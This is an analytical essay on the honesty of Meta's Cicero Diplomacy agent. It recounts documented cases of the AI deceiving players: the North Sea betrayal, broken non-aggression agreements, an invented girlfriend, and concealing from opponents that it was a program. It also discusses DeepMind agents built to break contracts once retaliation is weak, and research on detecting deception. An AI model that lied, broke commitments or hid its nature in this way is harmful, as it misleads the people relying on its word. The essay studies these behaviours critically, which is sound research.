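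Cicero most likely won because dialogue let a strong planner use its strength in a game that depends on talking, not because it was an exceptional negotiator. No one knows how many of its 25.8 points it would have lost by staying silent. The evidence is weakest for the intents and filters, which kept the messages in line with the plan. They improved the text in the experts' judgement but did not raise the score in any simulated game.

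## What the design guarantees about honesty, and what it leaves open

The team controlled Cicero's messages with intents partly to raise its score. The dialogue model writes from the orders Cicero plans to give, so the team could also present Cicero as an honest player in a game known for betrayal.

### What the team claimed

In the *Science* paper, Bakhtin and colleagues write that they reached human-level play while using the planner to keep the dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They add that basing each message on the action Cicero intends to play "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". Neither the training nor the planner measures honesty, so "maximizes" can only describe the team's choice to give the dialogue model Cicero's real plan rather than a false one.

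In its written announcement, Meta AI described Cicero's dialogue as "informing other players of its plans" and mentioned that Cicero revises those plans over time, but it did not call Cicero honest.

Team members went further in the Reddit Q&A and on Twitter. On Reddit, MetaAI_Official conceded that Cicero doesn't always follow through, because it may change its planned moves, but added that it "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, wrote there that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later. According to the LessWrong essay *we need to talk about cicero*, Mike Lewis, another of the paper's authors, said on Twitter that Cicero's messages match the actions it currently plans, but that "sometimes it changes its mind".

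The statements about intentional lying are about how Cicero produces its messages, so readers can largely judge them from its design. The claim that Cicero is "largely honest" is about its conduct over whole games, but Bakhtin and colleagues support it by describing the design rather than by counting how many promises Cicero kept.

### Lies, omissions, broken commitments and changes of plan

A player can fail to be honest in several ways, and a design that prevents one may allow the others. Suppose Cicero is playing Austria and Germany has an army in Bohemia.

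- Austria lies if it tells Germany that its army in Vienna will stay put while it plans to attack Bohemia. A person who lies says something he believes to be false. For Cicero, the nearest equivalent is a message that contradicts its current plan.
- Austria misleads by omission if it plans the attack but writes to Germany only about Russia, so that Germany leaves Bohemia without support. Everything it writes may be true.
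- Austria breaks a commitment if it agrees to leave Bohemia alone and then attacks, whatever it was planning when it agreed.
- Austria changes its mind without saying so if it plans to leave Bohemia alone, tells Germany this, then switches to the attack and lets Germany go on relying on the earlier message.

A player can break a commitment without lying if it later changes its mind and doesn't say so. If Austria announced the change in time, it would still be breaking its commitment, but Germany could defend itself.

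*we need to talk about cicero* illustrates this with two people who agree to share a flat. If one of them had already signed for another flat, he was deceiving the other from the start. If he instead gets a job offer in another town a week later and withdraws, he has changed his mind. But most people would think much worse of him if he kept quiet about the job for weeks than if he told the other person at once.

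### What the intent secures

Cicero's design prevents it from systematically lying about its own orders for the current turn by planning an attack and giving its dialogue model a friendly plan to write from. The planner chooses one action, the dialogue model writes from it, and Cicero submits the same action if nothing changes before the deadline. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the planner outputs a single action "to avoid inconsistency between dialogue and behavior". The training labels were also meant to pair a false promise with the orders promised, not the orders the player submitted, so a hostile plan should not prompt the friendly messages that people use to disguise an attack.

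The team based Cicero's messages on its real plan, even though such a message may warn a player whom Cicero is about to attack. Accepting this disadvantage makes the claim that Cicero does not lie intentionally more credible than a bare assurance would.

But the intent is only an input to the dialogue model, and the model's text can still contradict it. In the team's test of an early version of Cicero, the intent-correspondence check missed about a third of the contradictions. By those figures, about 0.9% of the messages that passed would contradict the intent, or about one message per league game. This estimate is rough because it rests on only seven missed contradictions.

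The check can also miss a lie when it would do the most damage. It rejects a message only if the message lowers the predicted probability of Cicero's planned action by more than half a percentage point. Suppose Cicero, playing Austria, has promised so convincingly to leave Bohemia alone that the order-prediction model gives the attack a probability of only 0.4%. If the planner then switches to the attack, Cicero could repeat the promise in new words and pass the check, because a probability of 0.4% cannot fall by half a point. The dialogue model might not write such a message, though, when given a hostile intent.

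These contradictions would mislead the player who receives them, but they would be errors of the dialogue model rather than lies the planner had chosen. This fits Goff's description of lying by accident.

### Revising the plan without notice

A message that matches Cicero's plan when sent may be out of date a minute later, because Cicero can change its plan between messages. It sent and received an average of 292 messages per league game, over at most 16 turns with negotiation. That gave it about 18 chances per turn to change its plan, though it sometimes reused an intent for several messages in a row.

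Nothing in the system requires Cicero to correct a message that a later change of plan has made false. Suppose Cicero, playing Austria, tells Italy that it will attack Bohemia and then, after hearing from Germany, decides not to. The intent-correspondence check applies only to new messages, so it doesn't cover the earlier message to Italy. The scheduler, which decides whether Cicero should write to someone, has no access to the plan. Bakhtin and colleagues add that, to save computation, they did not rerun the scheduler for one player when a message arrived from another. Germany's message can therefore change Cicero's plan without prompting Cicero to write to Italy.

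Cicero might still write to Italy for another reason, and the dialogue model would then have the new plan to work from. But, as in the exchange over Venice, the intent could not specify that the message should explain the change.

Running each conversation on a separate computer weakens the guarantee further, because a message could already be out of date when Cicero sent it. Each intent also covers only Cicero and one recipient. The dialogue model could read all six conversations, but the team describes no filter that compares the promises Cicero had made to different players.

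### Promises about later turns

Diplomacy players often make promises about the next season or year, such as help against Turkey once Russia is defeated. The intent offers much weaker protection against false promises of this kind, because its orders for later turns come from the imitation intent model, not the planner.

That model learned from the labelled messages, whose labels reflect what people proposed or promised, including promises they never kept. It therefore predicts what players tend to say they will do next, which may not be what they do. When Austria promises Italy help next spring, the promise may match the later orders in the intent, but no search has found that Austria should give those orders.

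Lewis's claim about current plans cannot cover promises about a later turn in the same way, because the planner has not yet planned that turn. When spring comes, the planner starts again from the new position. The promise can affect its choice only through the conversation, which the anchor policy takes as input.

### Helpful to whom?

Cicero proposes whichever plausible action for the recipient has the highest expected score for Cicero, although the paper calls its dialogue helpful as well as honest. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, an action can count as plausible because it benefits the recipient or because the recipient seems likely to play it given the conversation. Cicero might therefore propose a move that is bad for a trusting ally if his earlier messages suggest he would agree.

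The paper's sample message to Italy about Bohemia suggests that both powers would "be able to grow quickly". The intent contains the orders for the attack and the support, but no claim about who will grow. Suppose the support raises Austria's expected score by 0.03 and lowers Italy's by 0.01. If Italy is still likely enough to agree, Cicero could still make the proposal, and the dialogue model could give the same reason for it. No filter compares that reason with Italy's expected score.

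A request isn't a lie, and allies in Diplomacy expect each other to ask for things that suit them. But the reason given for a request can be false, and the intent doesn't prevent that. In their discussion of misuse, Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that a conversational agent may learn to nudge people towards its own objective. They note that Cicero's intents cover only plans in a board game, but that similar control over language might be used to teach someone a skill or to defraud them.

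### Leaving things out

Cicero omits information by design. Its value filter removes some messages that would help an opponent defend against Cicero's plan. Bakhtin and colleagues openly acknowledge this and compare it to rock-paper-scissors, in which a player should not reveal that he is about to play rock. They write that good communication in Diplomacy involves "discretion about the information revealed".

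The value filter ranks messages by Cicero's expected score, regardless of whether they are true. A false reassurance that keeps Germany from defending Bohemia would score higher than an accurate warning. The intent-correspondence check is supposed to remove the reassurance, but if it fails, the value filter won't penalize the message for being false and may even discard more truthful alternatives. This effect is limited because Cicero seldom applied the filter and used it to remove only the worst candidates.

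The rules for starting conversations also make Cicero less likely to write first to a player it plans to attack. After the first two years, a plan to cooperate with another player prompted Cicero to write to him, but a plan to attack him did not.

Cicero's opponents did not know they were playing against a program. The team told them after the experiment and asked for their consent before publishing their conversations. The claims about Cicero's honesty cover its moves, not whether it disclosed that it was a program.

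### What a promise is worth to the planner

Cicero's objective has no penalty for breaking promises. With a large enough penalty, a system could plan freely and still keep its word. Cicero's conversations affect its forecasts of what the other players will do, and so its estimate of what each action is worth. But in the final choice, only the anchor term, 0.003 · log τ(a), favours actions consistent with what Cicero itself has said. Bakhtin and colleagues describe this as a preference for consistency with the dialogue when several actions have similar values. As the toy example of the neighbour showed, a modest gain is enough to outweigh it.

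The anchor term favours what people would probably do after such a conversation, whether or not that is honest. It favours keeping the kinds of promises people usually keep, but it may also favour betraying an ally who has left his border empty if people tend to do that. The team removed the turns with the highest lie scores when training the model that labelled intents, but does not report doing so for the anchor policy.

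Cicero can be honest about its current plan and still betray a player later, even if none of its components ever contains a plan to deceive. It can agree to a truce sincerely, in the limited sense that its plan at that moment contains no attack, and then attack the same player when the planner finds a better option.

A planner built to win has to compare attacks on allies with other moves, and an ally who trusts Cicero and leaves a supply centre undefended makes an attack more attractive. The planner cannot plan messages to set up a betrayal several years ahead, because it considers their effects only for the current turn. But it can move towards positions that its value function rates highly, and some of these may be good partly because an ally is exposed.

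*we need to talk about cicero* rejects the defence that Cicero merely changes its mind. Its best argument is that an intention needs some stability. People rely on a stated intention because they expect it to last until something important happens, and we would hardly say someone had intentions if they changed every few seconds. On this view, Cicero's messages match its intents too briefly to count as honest, and its honesty depends on whether its words and moves together mislead another player.

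That is a fair objection to "largely honest" as a description of Cicero's conduct. It is weaker against the narrower claim that Cicero does not choose lies, which the design mostly supports for Cicero's own orders in the current turn. The essay goes too far in suggesting that Cicero's mixture of honesty and deception must be close to the best one for winning. Cicero could not calculate how a broken promise would affect later cooperation, so it could not find the best mixture. The essay's suspicion that the team was wilfully naive rests on thin evidence, largely the tone of Lewis's tweet and the team's awareness that honesty could be a disadvantage.

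These gaps made it possible for Cicero to deceive other players, but they don't show how often it did. Wongkamjan and colleagues studied later games between Cicero and people, and judged it less deceptive than human players.

### Agents that punish broken agreements

Two weeks after Meta's announcement, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) published a different approach to honesty in Diplomacy. The agents in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* negotiate through formal contracts instead of English. A contract between players i and j is a pair of sets, (Rᵢ, Rⱼ), containing the actions each may take on the next turn. Any action outside a player's set is a breach, so each player's promise is unambiguous.

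The researchers tested two kinds of contract. In a peace contract, neither player may move into a province the other occupies, or enter or hold one of his supply centres. The other kind specifies every order both players will give. To find good contracts, the agents simulate the next turn and look for a deal close to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises

(uᵢ − dᵢ) · (uⱼ − dⱼ).

Here u is a player's expected result with the deal and d is the result without it. If either player gains nothing, the product is zero, so the formula favours deals that benefit both. Cicero instead ranks its proposals by its own expected score.

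When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as those that could not. Kramár and colleagues then allowed some agents to break their contracts. A "Simple Deviator" agrees to a contract and then chooses its action as if the contract did not exist. Even these agents beat those that always kept their contracts. A "Conditional Deviator" looks for the action that works best if its partner keeps the agreement. These agents won two to three times as often as the faithful ones.

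The Simple Deviator does well by ignoring its agreements, without planning to deceive anyone. Unlike it, Cicero gives some weight to its own side of an agreement, through the anchor term, but too little to matter when another move has a clearly higher expected score.

The researchers then gave the faithful agents two ways to respond to a breach. "Binary Negotiators" refuse all further contracts with the offender for the rest of the game. "Sanctioning Agents" also try to make the offender lose, by choosing actions that maximise

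Vᵢ − αVⱼ,

where Vᵢ is the agent's own estimated chance of winning and Vⱼ the offender's. With α set to 1, reducing the offender's chance by one point is worth as much as raising its own by one point. When most of the players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won less often than they did.

A cleverer deviator might wait for a better moment. To test this, the researchers built a "Learned Deviator" that keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. They tuned both thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents, with over 40,000 games for each setting:

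| Behaviour of the best Learned Deviator | Peace contracts | Contracts for exact orders |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Advantage in wins over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The Learned Deviator kept nearly all its contracts because breaking them early did not benefit it. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, summarise the finding as "sanctioning broken promises helps keep them honest". But it still betrayed others once they could do little about it, and won slightly over half of the games in which it did so. Kramár and colleagues note that human players sometimes use the same strategy.

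They also found that the arrangement was not fully stable. Punishing others hurts the agent that does it, especially when many players break their contracts, so a Sanctioning Agent may do better if it stops punishing. Repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, might make cooperation last longer.

Cicero has no comparable rule for punishing players who break their word, although a quarrel in conversation can change its forecast of what they will do. Its incentives also differ from those of the Learned Deviator, which became reliable because the researchers tuned it on the results of whole games in which other agents punished its breaches. People could punish Cicero by refusing to cooperate or by attacking it, but the simulated games that trained its value function contained no promises, so it could not learn from them the consequences of breaking one. In the league,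 anonymity also kept players from carrying a grudge into the next game.

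## Broken promises and lies: the transcripts and the later human games

Cicero's design allowed it to mislead people, and the records of its games show that it sometimes did. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023; published in *Patterns* in May 2024) collects the best-known cases. The survey began as a critique of Meta's claim that Cicero was honest. Park told Courthouse News that he had found it suspicious for a program to do so well at this game while being "largely honest and helpful". A high rank is weak evidence of deceit, because much of Cicero's success came from its planner, but it was a fair reason to examine the games.

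The survey defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. A system can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals of its own. Park and colleagues hold that a commitment is honest only if the speaker means it when making it and later acts on it. They argue that Cicero violated both conditions and also told "bald-faced lies."

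### The North Sea

Their main example comes from league game 438141, in which Cicero played France against human players. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.

Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They reject the defence that Cicero merely changed its mind, because it made its promise to England only after planning the attack with Germany. But Cicero recomputed its plan after almost every message, so an agreement with Germany does not show what the plan was some minutes later, when Cicero wrote to England. At least three explanations fit the order of the messages:

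- The plan contained the attack throughout, and the dialogue model wrote a reassurance that contradicted it. The intent-correspondence check could have missed this, since a vague promise of protection might barely change the predicted orders. The value filter might even have favoured the message, because a reassured England would defend itself less.
- The plan changed back and forth. Cicero dropped the attack while talking to England and took it up again afterwards, so each message matched the plan when Cicero sent it.
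- The dialogue model was imitating how people talk. An intent cannot express a promise to defend England *if* someone invades, so the model had to supply the condition itself. If the promise concerned a later turn, no search had tested it.

The intents behind the messages would help to distinguish these explanations, but Park and colleagues argue from the messages alone. England was misled under any of the explanations, which counts as deception under a behavioural definition like theirs. Calling the deception "premeditated" is a stronger claim. The survey describes Cicero as planning in advance to build a fake alliance so that its victim would be left undefended, but the planner could not look beyond the current turn when evaluating a message's effect.

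### Agreements with England and Russia

The examples of betrayal need less interpretation. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone between them free of units, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite having a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia.

A change of plan is the most likely cause in both cases, since the planner would give up a truce for a move with a higher expected score. Imitation may also have contributed, since people readily agree to such zones and the dialogue model would have learned to do the same. We can't tell from the transcripts how much each contributed. But a broken agreement fails the second part of the test whatever the cause, and the planner chose the attack on Russia, as it chose all of Cicero's orders. This makes it hard to defend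 Mike Lewis's statement, quoted by Park and colleagues, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab".

Russia asked Cicero why it had attacked. Cicero answered that, to be honest, it had expected Russia to take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and then stab Austria. The dialogue model that wrote this answer had no access to the planner's reasons, and most likely wrote what a person in Austria's position would have written. The answer might still have been correct by coincidence, because the planner forecast Russia's moves and may have given an attack on Austria a high probability.

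### The invented girlfriend

The last example, Cicero's claim that it was on the phone with its girlfriend, has a clearer origin. Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's authors, posted the exchange on Twitter and explained that the team's infrastructure had gone down for ten minutes. Her colleague Miller suggested other causes for the silence, but in either case the dialogue model generated the reply.

This message could not have come from a plan, since intents contain only orders. People in the training games presumably explained absences this way, and the model copied them. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem more human. That is possible, but nothing in the exchange shows that the other player trusted Cicero more afterwards, and the system did not choose the lie for that purpose.

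### Meta's reply and other comment

When the *Patterns* article appeared, Meta sent a statement to Agence France-Presse, whose report ran in the Taipei Times (2024). According to the agency, Meta did not contest the claim about Cicero's deceptions. Meta called Cicero "purely a research project" with models trained only to play Diplomacy, and said it had no plans to use the research in its products.

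The statement doesn't resolve whether "largely honest" was accurate, or address the survey's concern that research on a game-playing system can help others build deceptive products. Meta had released Cicero's code and let researchers request the trained models, so that concern extended beyond Meta's own product plans.

Outside comment on the article was mostly about AI deception in general. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study claims current AI systems are already capable of tricking and manipulating* (2024), Heba Sailem of King's College London said that the article "underscores critical considerations for AI developers". Park had told Courthouse News that Cicero was "a master of deception". But Jonathan May, one of the researchers who later studied Cicero's games with people, said in an article from the USC Information Sciences Institute that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

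### Betrayal as part of the game

Everyone who plays Diplomacy knows that agreements are not binding. This is a good defence of how Cicero treated its opponents, who could expect the same from each other. It does little to support the claim that Cicero was largely honest, because a broken promise is still broken even if the rules allow it. The defence also doesn't cover lies about things outside the game, such as Cicero's invented girlfriend.

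Park and colleagues criticise Meta for choosing a competitive game. They suggest that an ethics board might have steered the project towards a purely cooperative one, because systems trained to win competitive games tend to become deceptive. This explains Cicero's false statements poorly. Its reinforcement learning used simulated games without messages, so that training never rewarded a lie. The dialogue model learned from human messages, including false ones. Park and colleagues describe Cicero as trained on a "truthful" subset of the data, but Meta's team used that subset only for the model that labelled messages with intents. However, expected score did influence which messages Cicero sent, through the choice of proposals and the value filter.

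### A few transcripts give no rate

The other objection is about how the examples were chosen. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games of Diplomacy, so anyone looking for broken promises could expect to find some. Park and colleagues write that they found numerous examples of deception, but the two they print from the league files come from a single game, and they took the exchanges about Russia and the girlfriend from Twitter.

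One clear case is enough to refute "never", but "largely" is a claim about frequency, so testing it requires a count. The survey accuses Meta of getting *Science* to publish a "falsehood unsupported by Meta's own data", which is a stronger charge than a handful of exchanges can support. Meta's team had not done a count either, so in 2023 it would have been fairer to say that the team had published an untested claim about Cicero's conduct.

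### Two dozen games with people who knew

The best counts come from 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran between people and Cicero, with over 200 hours of human play. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero played the remaining seats. Across all the games, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. Cicero won 20 games, compared with about 14 expected by chance from its share of the seats.

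The players knew that they would face a machine, and the researchers asked them to record more than they would in an ordinary game. Before each round of negotiation, the players entered the orders they planned to give. They marked every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. They also guessed which of their opponents were machines.

To compare words with moves, the researchers needed to turn English messages into orders. They used abstract meaning representation (AMR), which represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph of actions and the things involved in them. If England writes to Germany, "I will support you there", the graph should record a promise of support. The map and earlier messages determine which unit and province England means.

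Human annotators first did this for 8,878 utterances from the games Peskov and colleagues had collected. About half, 4,412, stated no intention about the game. Only 598 were complete, and most of the rest left out a unit, a place or a country that a player could work out from the map. The researchers then trained a parser on these examples. Its graphs scored 66.6 out of 100 for overlap with those made by people, up from 22.8 before the parser was adapted to Diplomacy, but it still made many mistakes.

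### Counting broken commitments

The researchers borrowed the idea of a broken commitment from the work of Kramár and colleagues on contracts. Suppose that player i promises the order a in a message, and let Aᵢ be the set of orders that i finally submits. The commitment is broken if

a ∉ Aᵢ.

Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as a promise, and the reason for a breach does not matter.

Persuasion requires a change in the recipient's orders. If player i suggests the order a to player j, the suggestion succeeds when

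a ∉ Bⱼ and a ∈ Aⱼ,

where Bⱼ contains the orders that j planned before the negotiation and Aⱼ those that j submits. For Cicero, the researchers took the planned orders from its logged intents. The measure can count a coincidence as persuasion, since j might have switched to the same move without being asked.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Successful suggestions |
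|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Per message, people broke commitments to each other about twice as often as Cicero broke commitments to them. People were also about twice as good at persuading each other as Cicero was at persuading them, although both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages. People found Cicero hard to persuade, as expected of a system that checks each proposal against its own expected score.

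The difference in broken commitments depends heavily on the denominator. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat and people sent about 107, but the detector found almost the same number of broken commitments per seat in each game, 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for people. The number of promises would be a better denominator, because a message that promises nothing cannot break a commitment. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report that number, so nobody can calculate from these figures what share of its promises Cicero kept.

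The detector is also inaccurate. Experts checked 4,792 messages for the researchers, confirming 20 of the 39 that the detector had flagged and finding eight that it had missed. If about half of all the flags were wrong, only about 27 of Cicero's 53 broken commitments to people were real. The comparison with people would still hold if the detector made the same errors with both, but the check does not separate Cicero's messages from people's.

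The detector looked back only as far as the previous message and could not recognise a broken alliance. In one game, a person playing Germany agreed with France to keep their border free of units and then moved into the Ruhr. The detector missed this because the agreement had developed over a long conversation. It might well have missed Cicero's promise to protect England over the North Sea too.

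### What people marked as lies

People marked 318 of their own messages as lies, 273 of them to Cicero and 45 to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent, but people wrote to Cicero more often than to each other. Accounting for that, people lied to Cicero more than twice as often, in about 5.3% of their messages to it compared with 2.0% of their messages to each other. The researchers suggest that people did so because they believed Cicero would not hold a grudge.

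Cicero's messages have no such labels, since nobody could ask it which ones it meant as lies. A close substitute would be to compare each message with the logged intent behind it. This would show how often Cicero's words contradicted its plan at the time, which is what the dispute over the North Sea is about. The researchers used the intents to measure persuasion but did not make that comparison.

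The labels also show that counting broken commitments misses many lies. People admitted to 273 lies to Cicero, but the detector found only 63 broken commitments by people to Cicero. Many lies in Diplomacy concern friendship, other players or the reasons for a move. Cicero could make false statements of these kinds too, so the finding that it was "less deceptive than people" applies only to promised orders.

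The comparison is even less clear because people change their minds after sending messages. In one game, a person playing England wrote "Yeah I am holding London", marked the message as true, and then moved the army from London to Edinburgh. Experts reviewed 1,611 human messages and judged 16 to be lies, only three of which the senders had marked as lies. At least some of the others were probably honest when written. Cicero's developers defended it by saying that its messages matched its plans when sent and that the plans changed later. The same defence applies to some human promises.

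However, players marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. They were poor judges of lying. Of the 162 messages from other people that they suspected, the senders had marked only five as lies. Players may have taken Cicero's contradictions for deceit, or simply distrusted anyone they thought was a machine. In the survey after the games, 45% of 42 responses agreed that human players had communicated transparently, and only 17% agreed that the AI players had.

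### How well people spotted the machine

The researchers measured the players' guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of accused opponents who were Cicero with the share of Ciceros the player identified. A perfect score is 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn of movement to 0.81 at the end of the game, and even people playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77.

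Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero once they know it may be present. Players' scores rose during the game, which suggests that they learned something. But roughly two thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero, so a player who called every opponent a machine would have scored nearly 0.8. The players themselves did not seem very confident. About 29% of survey responses agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs", and 33% disagreed.

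### Less deceptive than people, but still deceptive

Wongkamjan and colleagues count how often players fail to submit the orders they promised, and Park and colleagues show that some of Cicero's messages misled people. Both can be right, because a player can break fewer promises per message than the average Diplomacy player and still break one or two in a game. Human play is also a low standard of honesty, since people in these games had an incentive to lie and often did.

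May's remark also helps to reconcile them. A deceiver has to get the victim to act on a false belief, and only about one in nine of Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded. The survey calls Cicero an "expert liar", which implies skill at this, but the later games don't support that description. They don't show that Cicero was largely honest either, since the detector missed most kinds of false statement. The best-supported description is that Cicero sometimes broke its word, though no more often than the people it played, and was usually less persuasive than they were.

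### Detecting offers that are too good to be true

The same group later used part of Cicero to look for deception by people. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, describe a detector named CTRL-D that uses Cicero's value function to judge whether a proposal would suit a deceiver. Suppose player j proposes that player i give the orders âᵢ and promises to give âⱼ in return. Let aᵢ be what i would otherwise have done and aⱼ what j might do in place of the promise. With u for a player's expected score, the detector calculates three numbers:

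- Bait = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ), or how much i would gain by accepting if j kept the promise.
- Switch = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ), or how much i would lose if j broke it.
- Edge = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ), or how much j would gain from i's acceptance while breaking it.

For example, Austria might ask Italy to move its army from Venice to Tyrolia for a joint attack on Germany, and promise to leave its own unit in Trieste. With invented numbers, Italy's expected score is 0.14 if it stays in Venice and 0.16 if it moves and Austria keeps its word, so the bait is 0.02. If Austria instead takes the empty Venice, Italy's score drops from 0.16 to 0.09, so the switch is 0.07. Austria would score 0.19 from that attack but only 0.14 if the Italian army had stayed, so the edge is 0.05. All three differences are positive, which makes the offer suspicious.

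A small neural network then combines the three numbers with a representation of the message's wording to determine whether to flag the message. The researchers tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages from the games of Peskov and colleagues, including 80 that the senders had marked as lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of them correctly, and missed the other 61 lies. In 41 of those, the parser had found no proposal to evaluate.

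For comparison, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to judge which messages were lies, given the board and the orders Cicero predicted. It caught 55% of the lies but flagged almost half of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of its flags were right. It often treated any difference between a promise and Cicero's predicted orders as a lie, although a player usually has several reasonable moves. Because the model was small, the result is weak evidence about what larger ones could do.

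CTRL-D's one false alarm came from judging a promise by incentives. Germany could have gained in the short term by breaking its promise to Russia not to interfere with a move into Galicia, but kept it. The researchers also ran the detector on the large collection of games that Meta had shared with them. It flagged 1.4% of the messages, and reviewers who compared the promises with the final orders agreed with 73% of the flags. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report a separate result for Cicero's messages, so their work adds a way to detect deception but no new estimate of how often Cicero deceived people.

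They want such a detector to warn players before they accept a doubtful offer, so they aimed to catch as many lies as possible. CTRL-D instead catches few lies but makes few false accusations. A player could take its warnings seriously but could not assume that an offer without a warning was safe.

### Players who were not told

Cicero's league opponents also had a false impression of who they were playing. webDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some kinds of game include AI players, but the team did not tell people in the league when they were playing against Cicero.

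Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for not telling players that they were playing with an AI. They wanted to find out whether Cicero could pass as a human player, and they wanted a fair comparison with human players, since people who knew might attack it or favour it. The team told the players afterwards, asked for consent to publish their conversations, and offered them ways to get in touch.

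The later games support the team's worry about fairness. People who knew that Cicero was playing lied to it more than twice as often as to each other and were twice as likely to suspect its messages. Cicero still won most of those games. The team therefore had good reason to keep Cicero's presence secret if it wanted to compare Cicero with people on equal terms, but it didn't need secrecy just to show that Cicero could beat them.

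The objection to the secrecy is that consent came too late. Players could refuse to have their conversations published, but by then they had already spent two hours negotiating with a machine. Players who accept that an opponent may lie about Bohemia have not necessarily accepted that the opponent may not be a person, and a general notice on a website is weak evidence that they have. Park and colleagues argue for "bot-or-not" laws that would require companies to disclose when customers are talking to a chatbot. Bakhtin and colleagues themselves mention compulsory disclosure in commercial and political uses as a possible protection against manipulation.

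The stakes in a free online game were low, and Vice's *Meta's board gaming AI learned not to lie* describes the site's community as extremely receptive to the researchers. That goodwill counts in the team's favour, but it does not show what each of the 82 opponents would have chosen if asked beforehand. It was also difficult to conceal that Cicero was an AI through silence alone, because a model trained to write like a person will sometimes invent details of a human life, as Cicero did when it mentioned a girlfriend.

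## Planner above language model, or language model as planner

Cicero's dialogue model writes messages for a plan chosen by another component. In 2022 other researchers tried the reverse, using a language model as the planner that chooses what to do next and other components to carry it out. SayCan, a robot system from *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), gives a language model an instruction and a set of skills the robot has already learned. The model scores how useful each skill would be as the next step, and learned value functions estimate whether the robot can perform it in its current surroundings. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a language model alternate between written reasoning and actions. To answer a question, the model might write down which fact it needs, look it up through a simple interface to Wikipedia, and use the result to reason about what to do next.

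### The arrangements compared

In the Bohemian example, Cicero's planner picks the attack by estimating scores, and the dialogue model then asks Italy for support. A ReAct-style player would do all of this in text. It might write that Germany looks weak in Bohemia and that Italy could help, then message Italy, read the reply and write its orders.

| | Cicero | SayCan | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | The game's scoring rule | A person's instruction | The task in the prompt |
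| Form of the plan | Orders for Cicero and one recipient | A sequence of learned skills | Free text, revised after each result |
| What the language model decides | How to word a message | Which feasible skill to try next | Every action, and the reasons for it |
| Typical error | A message that doesn't fit the plan, or a plan based on a wrong forecast | A feasible step that doesn't help | A false statement that later steps rely on |
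| Needed for a new task | A simulator, human records and new training | New skills and value functions | New instructions and a new interface |
| Main cost of building | Labelled conversations, self-play and expert checks | Training the skills and their values | Access to a capable language model |

The two designs are more alike than the table shows. Cicero's anchor policy also comes from a language model, one that predicts orders instead of writing messages. piKL combines that model's probabilities with learned values, much as SayCan does with its language model's preferences. But SayCan's values estimate whether the robot can carry out an action, while Cicero's estimate how much an action would help Cicero. Cicero's planner can therefore overrule the anchor policy when the usual human move is a bad one, whereas SayCan's values cannot correct its language model when it is wrong about what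 the task requires.

A plan in free text can hold much more than an intent can, such as an offer that depends on Italy's answer, a role for a third player, or an alliance meant to last until 1905. But no program can directly calculate the value of such a plan or compare a message with it order by order.

A language-model planner also benefits more from a better language model. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* reports that a stronger language model alone improved the robot's performance. A stronger dialogue model would have improved Cicero's messages, but the planner would still have chosen its moves the same way.

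Errors are harder to trace when one model does everything. Yao and colleagues argue that written reasoning helps a model keep track of its plan and makes its behaviour easier to interpret. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the method works because of this reasoning. In its tests on simulated household tasks, several GPT models did better when the reasoning was not interleaved with the actions, and weak or irrelevant guidance did not make them worse. These were older models, but the result is a reason not to assume that the written reasoning causes the action. With Cicero, researchers can at least compare a message with the logged intent to see whether the dialogue model departed from the plan.

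### Why the planner came first in Diplomacy

Diplomacy suits a separate planner unusually well. The rules determine the exact result of any set of orders, so the planner can try thousands of combinations in a simulator before choosing one. A program can list the legal orders, and the scoring rule provides a numerical reward for training through self-play.

The team also had good reason not to leave strategy to the language models it had, because agents that only copied human players did badly against Cicero.

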